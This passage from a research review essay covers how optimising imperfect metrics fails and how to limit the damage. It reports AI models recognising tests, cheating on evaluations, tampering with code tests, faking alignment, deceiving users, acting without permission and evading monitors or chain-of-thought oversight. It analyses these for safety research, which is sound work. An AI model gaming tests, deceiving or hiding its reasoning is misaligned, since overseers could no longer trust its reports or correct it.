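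If true utility has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model must also have nearly the same average utility, even though it earns a very high proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve "catastrophic Goodhart". The light-tail assumption seems more worrying for safety. If harm has a heavy tail, because a few disasters account for much of the total, the calculation in the table applies to harm as well. A policy could then stay extremely close to the reference model and do far more harm on average.

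Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of true utility. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's multiplier, e^(U/β), is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). Because the error X is independent of true utility V, its factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, and the policy favours high utility exactly as if the proxy had no error. If the tails are light enough for the multipliers to have a finite total, weakening the penalty keeps increasing average utility.

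It matters a great deal here whether the error is independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of utility. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all the very highest scores then come from answers inside this band, because only those answers can have errors that raise their scores. As the developer demands ever higher scores, average utility approaches a limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because an answer at the top of the band needs the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, demanding higher scores eventually stops increasing average utility.

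Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

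Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that returned the best one 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama's ordinary output, but its average reward would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point. With a heavy-tailed reward, a small divergence could produce a large rise. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and it measured only the total reward, from which they infer that the error probably has a light tail too.

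If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually failed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on true utility, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved score also tends to make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, the capped reward omits important differences between outcomes. A trading system with a capped reward has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A safety score with a maximum of 10 would likewise be the same for a serious mistake and a disaster.

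### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that unhackability excludes nearly every proxy anyone would use. They also want a definition of hacking that ignores absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximising that proxy does damage, but nobody would say the optimiser had hacked a good measure.

Laidlaw and colleagues define hackability relative to a base policy, such as a reference model or typical human driving. A metric counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short journeys. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But when the researchers maximised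 average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

The safety metric in the example with 10,000 answers is hackable under this definition too, even though its verdicts have a correlation of 0.98 with true harm. Every policy that returns only passing answers earns a perfect score, including one that returns only the 20 harmful answers the metric missed.

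The definition does lead to a useful bound. Let G_true and G_proxy be a policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the policy does only things that the base policy might also do, then

G_true ≥ (1/r) · [ G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of how many times likelier each output has become, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio instead, so making a rare kind of answer 90 times likelier counts for much more in χ² than in KL. The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The χ² divergence limits how much of a policy's gain can come from the remainder.

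For best-of-n on one prompt, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy's scores follow a normal distribution, the bound guarantees an improvement in true reward only when the correlation exceeds the value in the last column:

| n | Gain in proxy, in standard deviations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

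Optimisation may still help when the correlation is lower. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, any positive correlation is enough for optimisation to help at every n. The table gives the correlation a developer needs if the errors could follow the worst pattern consistent with r.

The bound is useful because r describes ordinary outputs, so a developer can estimate it by having people label a sample from the reference model, and then work out how much selection that correlation can justify. Few other results connect a metric's accuracy before selection with its behaviour afterwards. However, best-of-100 requires a higher correlation than one would expect from a cost model that orders about three pairs in four correctly.

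Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that penalises χ² divergence. They applied the penalty to the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation. The difference matters over long periods. In a simulation of diabetes care, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. For a chatbot that answers once, the two comparisons are equivalent.

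The table shows the median true reward in four of their five environments, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
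| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in every setting, while the χ² penalty always beat the base policy. In pandemic control, however, the penalty achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. Each figure uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer without access to the true reward would find harder to identify. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

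Other researchers have adopted the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that its repaired reward is not hackable, meaning that the policy maximising that reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, but a developer could realistically hope to achieve it.

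### Features the metric leaves out

The robot's proxy omitted the kitchen, and the safety metric in the paracetamol example did not account for bad medical advice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an optimiser pursues a score that leaves out some of what people care about.

The model describes the world as a list of features. People's utility rises with every feature, but increasing any feature uses limited resources. The proxy includes only some of the features. If optimisation converges, it must drive every omitted feature to its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted feature to an included one.

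One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and all start at 5, which gives a utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, optimisation raises these to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

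The result depends on where the features start. If all four had started at 2, the same optimisation would have raised utility from 8 to 14.1. A more complete proxy also does less damage. If the proxy included three of the four features, utility would end at 17.3.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further and gives conditions under which utility falls below any chosen level. First, at least one omitted feature must be able to get bad enough. Second, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each further gain in a feature brings less benefit or uses more resources. Under these conditions, the result holds for every proxy that omits a feature and every optimiser that pursues such a proxy to the end.

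The model's weak point is its assumption that features always compete. It assumes that people value every feature and that every feature uses resources, so a trade-off is inevitable. In the real world, many valued features improve together. For example, a recommender that shows people the same thing all day may lose them, so diversity can support engagement. Real systems also choose actions, and one action usually changes several features at once. The more features a proxy includes, the harder it is to improve them all while ruining the ones it leaves out.

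If so, how incomplete a metric can safely be depends on how strong the optimiser is. A weak optimiser cannot improve the measured features without also improving the unmeasured ones, so improving the proxy improves everything. A stronger one may find ways to separate them, and the same metric then becomes dangerous. Whether metrics stay good enough would depend on whether they improve faster than the systems that optimise them. The theorem does not settle this because it assumes an optimiser that can already make any trade-off between features that resources allow.

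In the same model, optimising a suitable proxy does give a true improvement if the optimiser leaves the features omitted from the proxy unchanged. People can also improve matters step by step if the optimiser wastes no resources and they replace the proxy often enough, each time including the features that matter most at that moment.

### Goodhart's law at the extreme

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask how anyone could find out whether virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call the claim that it would the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It is weak because it concerns only the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, not whether anyone will build such an optimiser. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

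According to one representative argument, people cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms. An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt the surroundings humans need to live, since it can use almost anything as a resource. On the same argument, restrictions on what the AI may do would fail against a powerful enough system, which could persuade people to act for it, copy itself, or disable the restriction.

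A theoretical model can test this argument only if it represents what the argument relies on. It must allow an AI to take apart nearly everything, include human extinction as a possible outcome, and offer some way around restrictions. It must also not treat the things people value as basic variables. The omitted-feature model does, so it reveals little about extinction.

A rigorous proof would also require a model whose best strategies experts can work out. The real world meets every condition except this one. Simple mathematical models meet this one but leave out most of the others. Experiments can't easily replace a proof, because they may require building the powerful systems whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the risk might therefore be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

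This is a conjecture about difficulty. They do not prove that no manageable model exists, and they allow that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. Their argument also gives no reason to doubt experiments on milder forms of Goodhart's law, such as those with gold-standard reward models. But it does imply that the lack of a convincing demonstration is poor evidence either way about the extreme case.

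### Impossibility proofs and worst cases

Skalse and colleagues' theorem is an impossibility result, so a better training method cannot get round it. Developers can avoid its conclusion only by restricting the policies or the optimisation.

Fluri and colleagues also prove an impossibility result, but it rules out only guarantees based on training error alone. A particular reward model may still be perfectly good, but a developer needs further evidence to show that, for example about how the network generalises to rare answers.

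Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, there are worthless policies with high reward and tiny KL divergence, but they do not prove that training finds them. They think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could still let true utility improve. The decline in true utility that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is inevitable in their model, but it can be avoided wherever features do not compete or people can step in. The extinction-level law remains a hypothesis.

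Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality and the limits on best-of-n are worst-case guarantees, so they hold for any pattern of errors, but they require a strong correlation or very little selection. Methods such as pessimism and quantilizers try to achieve more within those limits by deliberately not pursuing the highest scores.

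## When the measured system can act on the measurement

Best-of-n finds a metric's errors only by chance. It can multiply the rate of missed harm by at most n, but this limit helps only if the starting rate is low. In the example with 10,000 answers, 0.21 per cent of passing answers were harmful, assuming the assistant wrote them without regard to the filter. If the assistant could predict what the filter misses and write accordingly, the share might be 20 per cent, and the limit would be useless from n = 5, where it reaches 100 per cent.

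A system that can predict how people or software will score its output can search for errors in the metric, which makes it the adversary Manheim and Garrabrant describe. It may also behave differently when its circumstances look like a test, in which case the metric describes only its behaviour under test. Neither requires malice, because training reinforces whatever scored well. If developers score a system only in circumstances it can recognise, training reinforces a good habit confined to those circumstances as much as a general one.

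### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured it in 12 models across 13 benchmarks by asking each model to judge whether a transcript came from an evaluation. The models achieved an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and colleagues had earlier used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 where models acted as agents.

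Suppose a system does harm 10 per cent of the time when it takes a situation for real, and never when it takes it for a test. Suppose too that its ratings of tests and of real situations follow normal distributions of equal width, and that it draws the line halfway between them. An auditor would then see the following:

| AUROC | Situations classified correctly | Harm rate in tests | Harm rate in real use |
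|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 0.83 | 75% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 1.2% | 8.8% |

In the last row, the tests understate the harm by a factor of seven. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.2 per cent figure more precise but would not correct this error.

The table assumes that the system acts on what it recognises, which the AUROC figures don't show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers. The probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The models therefore carry this information, but it may have no effect on what they write.

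In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported more direct evidence. They had trained two OpenAI reasoning models not to take covert actions, such as quietly withholding information relevant to a task, and these actions became much rarer in tests. But the models' written reasoning also more often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that increasing this awareness reduced covert actions, while decreasing it made them more common. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. The test scenarios were artificial and built to provoke misbehaviour, so the results do not show how often covert actions occur in everyday use.

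The bias could also make the test overstate the danger, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction might do things in it that it would not do to real people.

Counting how often models mention being tested is an unreliable way to measure whether they recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* calls such mentions a lower bound, because models that don't reason in writing mention being tested less than 1 per cent of the time but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A threshold based on what models write would favour those that recognise a test but don't mention it.

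### One set of runs and three scores

When a system exploits a test, evaluators also have to decide how to score the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

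| How METR treats a detected cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative about a high time horizon. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR thinks prompts and task wording influence how much a model cheats. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

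These figures show that a score can change more than twentyfold depending on the rule for counting exploits. The time horizon measures capability, not how much harm the model does, but anyone who reports a safety score for a system that exploits its tests also has to choose such a rule.

### Training against a detector

A developer who can detect cheating will want to penalise it, but a fall in the number of flags does not by itself show that the model cheats less. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 tasks and a detector flags 90 of those cases. Training the model with this penalty reduces the flags to 9. The model may now cheat on 10 tasks, with the detector still catching 90 per cent of cases. Or it may still cheat on 100, in ways that the detector catches only 9 per cent of the time. Both produce 9 flags, because the number of flags is the number of tasks on which the model cheats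 multiplied by the proportion the detector catches.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR could become more worried if future models displayed far fewer undesirable propensities, since they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

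The size of the penalty matters, but only up to a point. Let a successful hack earn a reward of 1 and an honest failure earn 0, and let every flagged answer lose c. If the detector flags a share r of hacks and a share f of honest answers, a hack earns 1 − rc on average and an honest failure earns −fc. Hacking is worse than failing honestly only if

c > 1 / (r − f).

The penalty must exceed 1.25 when r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and 2.5 when r = 0.7 and f = 0.3. If the model finds a kind of hack that the detector flags no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough.

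A controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared detectors of different quality. The model learned to solve programming problems in an environment where a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. The researchers ran the full set of tests themselves, so they always knew which answers were hacks. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. After 200 training steps with the loophole and no countermeasure, it hacked in about 79 per cent.

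When a detector flagged an answer, the researchers either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer or screened the answer out so that it had no influence on training. They repeated each combination of detector and method three times. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept hacking near zero and screening kept it to 0.9 per cent, and both versions solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Screening allowed slightly more hacking because it removed the hacks but kept correct answers in which the model had also replaced the test, and this behaviour became more common.

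When the researchers flipped some of the perfect detector's labels to make it 90 per cent accurate, hacking took over in one of the three penalty runs and averaged 15 per cent across all three. This fits the arithmetic above, since a penalty of 1 is less than 1.25. By the same arithmetic, hacking should be worse at 70 per cent accuracy, but no penalty run at that accuracy exceeded 20 per cent hacking. Training may have been too short for the model to learn that hacking still increased its reward.

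A probe that was only 80 per cent accurate during training did better than the 90 per cent detector, and the runs that used it as a penalty ended with no hacking. A language model acting as judge also did surprisingly well. Its accuracy dropped from 67 per cent on held-out examples to about 50 per cent during training, but it still caught about 85 to 95 per cent of hacks because most of its mistakes were false alarms. Using it as a penalty protected against hacking but significantly reduced coding ability. When the researchers used it for screening, hacking became the dominant behaviour in two of three runs.

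Across all the runs, detector accuracy correlated with coding performance, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. Accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the amount of hacking, though three runs per combination could easily have been too few to detect one. The results suggest that a detector's overall accuracy mostly determines how much coding ability the model loses, while whether the detector stops hacking depends more on which errors it makes. In the runs where hacking took over, detectors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy from start to finish. There were too few of these runs to establish the cause, but earlier research has shown that models can learn to evade monitors during training.

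This experiment was unusually easy to interpret because the full tests could show whether a model had stopped hacking or was still hacking undetected. A developer who trains a model against a detector of deception or harmful advice has no equivalent way to check.

### What learned hacking leads to

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also misbehave in other settings. They gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to such hacks. Once the model had learned to exploit these environments, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing code checks, where it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage.

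Ordinary safety training with human feedback then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in some tasks where the model acted as an agent. A developer who measured safety only through chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

OpenAI researchers had obtained a weaker result a few months earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned reward hacking and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of it. Both scored 0 per cent on the paper's main test of misalignment. The paper nevertheless reports that reward hacking caused some misaligned behaviours on other tests, and that in the GPT-4o version an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became more active on the main test's prompts, despite the zero score. Nobody has established how much a more active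 feature matters if behaviour stays the same.

Anthropic found that a penalty based on an accurate detector limited the spread, and that inoculation prompting did too. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn hacking as a form of disobedience. In the Qwen experiment, inoculation gave only patchy protection against hacking itself. These results are compatible because a model can keep hacking without generalising from it.

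A flawed training metric can therefore do more harm than the earlier sections assumed. Those sections counted only the harm to the outputs that exploited an error. If learned hacking generalises, an error in a coding test can also make a model more dangerous in tasks that the test never measured.

### Measures kept out of training

One response to the dilemma is to train against some signals and hold others out. A held-out measure never influences the reward, so training does not directly push the model to score better on it. The best-known candidate is a monitor that reads the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer.

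Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will tamper with a test, and then presents the result as an honest solution. A grader that checks only the result can penalise the tampering if it detects it. If a grader also penalises the written plan, the easiest way for the model to avoid that penalty may be to tamper without writing the plan down. If no grader checks the reasoning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues, the reasoning may still contain information that the model's outputs are "explicitly rewarded against displaying, such as intent to misbehave".

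OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, adopt this division of labour. The Indian Express reports that they call for developers to penalise attempts to exploit training environments but to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early, and following them takes some care. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that this had done little damage to monitoring.

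Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning removes the direct pressure on it, but training on answers can still change how the model reasons in writing, because the same weights produce both. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But by September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reported that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

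Researchers also measure whether models can control their reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, treats a low score as good news because a model that could change its reasoning when observed might make an evaluation overestimate its safety. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, with most below 10 per cent. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the rate by up to four percentage points. The effect is small, but it shows that a safety measure can change with what the model is told about the measurement.

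The March study found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut this kind of control by more than a factor of ten. In November, however, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. They also found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. They call both measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. A held-out measure can therefore lose its value even if nobody trains against it.

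### Choosing between models by a held-out measure

A measure that never enters the reward can still determine which model a company releases. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor had, and had carried out tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Withholding the model was surely right, but a company that keeps training and testing models until one passes is selecting on the test, much as best-of-n sampling selects among answers.

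Suppose one training run in ten produces a deceptive model, and the tests catch 90 per cent of deceptive models and pass every honest one. Of the models that pass, 1.1 per cent are deceptive, however many candidates failed beforehand. If nine runs in ten produce a deceptive model, 47 per cent of those that pass are deceptive. A developer doesn't know which rate applies, but the number of failures is evidence. The first four models would all be rejected about once in 15,000 times at the lower rate and 43 per cent of the time at the higher rate. The developer should therefore be much less confident in a model that passes on the fifth attempt than in one that passes on the first, even if their scores are identical.

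Selection of this kind is still far weaker than training. If a developer trains ten models independently and releases the one with the best held-out score, the released model is at most ten times as likely to hide its intentions as a model from a single run. Training on the score could push the model towards hiding them at every step. The tenfold limit assumes that the developer does not use the test results to redesign the training. In practice, a team that sees a model fail will change the data or the graders and try again, so each candidate depends on the previous one's results. Repeating this partly optimises the models for the held-out score, even though the score is not part of the reward.

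Working to raise a safety score may also reduce the harm it is meant to track. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI observed during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, and that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI built new tests from those incidents and reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. That behaviour provided a separate check on whether the score still tracked safety. However, the claim is OpenAI's own, and behaviour in use is a good check only on harms that someone notices.

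The chain of thought may soon come under the same kind of pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI had proposed safety standards for all developers to share. The criteria for passing the first capability threshold would focus on whether people can monitor a model's workings. Companies would then have a commercial reason to choose architectures, training data and candidate models that score well on monitorability, even if no grader read a chain of thought.

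## Ways to optimise an imperfect metric less dangerously

Developers will keep optimising imperfect metrics because they have no perfect ones. Several methods make this less dangerous, but each relies on something besides the metric, such as the reference model's ordinary good behaviour or a set of human labels, and its protection fails without it.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the options in a reference distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, weighted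 by their original probabilities. If the reference distribution is what human traders ordinarily do and q is 0.01, the quantilizer can cause a crash at most 100 times as often as they do.

The proof takes one line. Options in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. If P(y) is the reference probability of option y, and harm is never negative, then

average harm = (1/q) · Σ P(y) · harm(y), summed over the top fraction, ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(y) · harm(y), summed over all options.

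In the example with 10,000 answers, 0.21 per cent of passing answers are harmful, so with q = 0.01 the chance of returning a harmful one is at most 21 per cent. The chance reaches 21 per cent if all 20 harmful answers are among the top hundredth of the 9,520 passing answers, which contains about 95.

No software can rank every possible answer, but it can draw N answers and return one of the top qN at random. The ceiling of 1/q still holds. Best-of-100 is the case where N = 100 and q = 0.01, so a quantilizer with that q has the same ceiling. The two differ when the developer has enough computation to draw more answers. If the missed answers score highest on helpfulness, best-of-1,000 returns a harmful answer 88 per cent of the time, while picking at random from the top ten of 1,000 answers does so at most 21 per cent of the time.

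The bound holds regardless of the score's errors. It also holds for average harm when harm has a heavy tail, where a limit on KL divergence can fail. But a ceiling of 21 per cent is a weak safety guarantee. To lower it to 1 per cent, the developer would have to raise q to 0.21, and the average returned answer would fall from the 99.5th percentile of helpfulness to about the 90th.

The base rate matters even more. If an attacker finds a prompt for which 43 per cent of passing answers are harmful, a ceiling of 100 times that rate is above 100 per cent and rules nothing out. The reference model must also succeed at the task fairly often. If only one answer in a million solves a problem, q has to be around a millionth, and the ceiling is a million times the base rate. Repeated selection also weakens the bound. A system that picks from the top quarter of continuations at each of four stages could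 make a harmful answer 4⁴ = 256 times as likely.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduces inference-time pessimism, which replaces the quantilizer's sharp cut with a gradual one. It aims for the distribution with the highest average proxy reward minus β/2 times the χ² divergence from the reference model. Rare answers are where a reward model is most likely to be wrong, and the χ² penalty restrains them more than a KL penalty would. With scores between 0 and R_max, the algorithm works as follows:

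1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which max(score − λ, 0)/β averages 1 over those answers.
3. Draw fresh answers one at a time, rejecting any that score below λ and accepting the others with probability (score − λ)/(R_max − λ). Return the first one accepted.
4. If N draws produce no acceptance, return one more draw without selection.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.5, and the target distribution gives the best answer 75 per cent of the probability and the second-best 25 per cent. With β = 0.3, the cut-off falls to 0.2, and the top three answers get 50, 33 and 17 per cent. With β = 0.05, the best answer gets all of the probability.

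The acceptance rule depends on an answer's score, not its rarity. Even so, under the target distribution no answer, however rare, can become more than 1 + R_max/β times as likely as before, however large N is. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is 11, so the chance of harm in the 10,000-answer example cannot exceed 2.3 per cent. With the same values, a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely.

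The paper's main guarantee concerns regret, which here means the shortfall in average true reward relative to some comparison policy. With the right β and enough draws,

regret ≤ constant · √(C · ε²).

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers to the prompt. C, the coverage coefficient, is 1 plus the comparison policy's χ² divergence from the reference model, so it is low when the reference model often gives the comparison policy's answers. If 1 per cent of the reference model's answers are good, and the comparison policy returns only those, in their original proportions, C is 100. √(Cε²) is then 0.1 if ε is 0.01, but 1 if ε is 0.1. An error of 1 spans the whole reward scale, so in that case the bound is uninformative.

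The paper proves that no method limited to sampling answers and looking up their scores and probabilities can do much better, because its worst-case regret must be at least a quarter of the square root of C · ε². Best-of-n can do worse. Even with the best n, its guarantee depends on the cube root of C · ε², which is 0.22 when the square root is 0.1, and the guarantee weakens as n grows beyond that.

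A regret bound gives only a weak guarantee against rare harm, however. Suppose the reward model overrates 0.21 per cent of answers by the full scale and is exact on the rest. Then ε² is 0.0021, and with C = 10, √(Cε²) is 0.14. If a harmful answer loses the full reward and a harmless one loses nothing, a shortfall of 0.14 allows harm in about one answer in seven. The best β also depends on ε and C, and the developer probably knows neither.

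The researchers tested the method on questions with known correct answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the small model Phi-3-Mini used each method with a budget of 8,192 answers:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
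| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences across all the tests were not statistically significant, even though the researchers used the best β for each case. They suspect that tests with only right and wrong answers favour best-of-n, because the stricter kind of coverage it needs is no harder to satisfy in those tests than the weaker kind.

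### Finding the stopping point

A developer who has examples scored by the true reward can look for the hacking threshold directly. HedgeTune, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues propose for this, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and converts each proxy score to a percentile u. Write r(u) for the true reward at that percentile. For best-of-n, HedgeTune then solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

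The left-hand side is the rate at which average true reward changes as n increases, and this rate is zero at the threshold. In the earlier toy example, where r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the equation reduces to n² = 156, so n is about 12.5, which HedgeTune rounds to 12.

For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and adjusts how strongly the random choice favours high scores. It stops when proxy score and true reward are no longer positively correlated among the returned answers. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with trained proxies, HedgeTune reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that best-of-n showed after the peak.

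The true scores are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, and their experiments with trained proxies relied on a gold reward model. A developer who follows this advice finds the point at which the judge stops rating answers as better, so any harm the judge misses doesn't affect where the algorithm stops.

Human labels would be better, but measuring rare harm requires many of them. Of 1,000 labelled answers, ten fall in the top 1 per cent of proxy scores. Best-of-100 returns an answer from that top 1 per cent about 63 per cent of the time, so an estimate of the true reward of best-of-100 depends heavily on those ten labels. If 0.21 per cent of answers are harmful, the whole sample would contain about two harmful answers.

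### Setting the limit from labelled harm

Conformal risk control also uses labels, but it produces a guarantee instead of an estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any bounded measure of error that can only fall as a system becomes more cautious. For a safety filter, the developer chooses a limit α on harm, has people label n answers, and sets the loosest threshold at which

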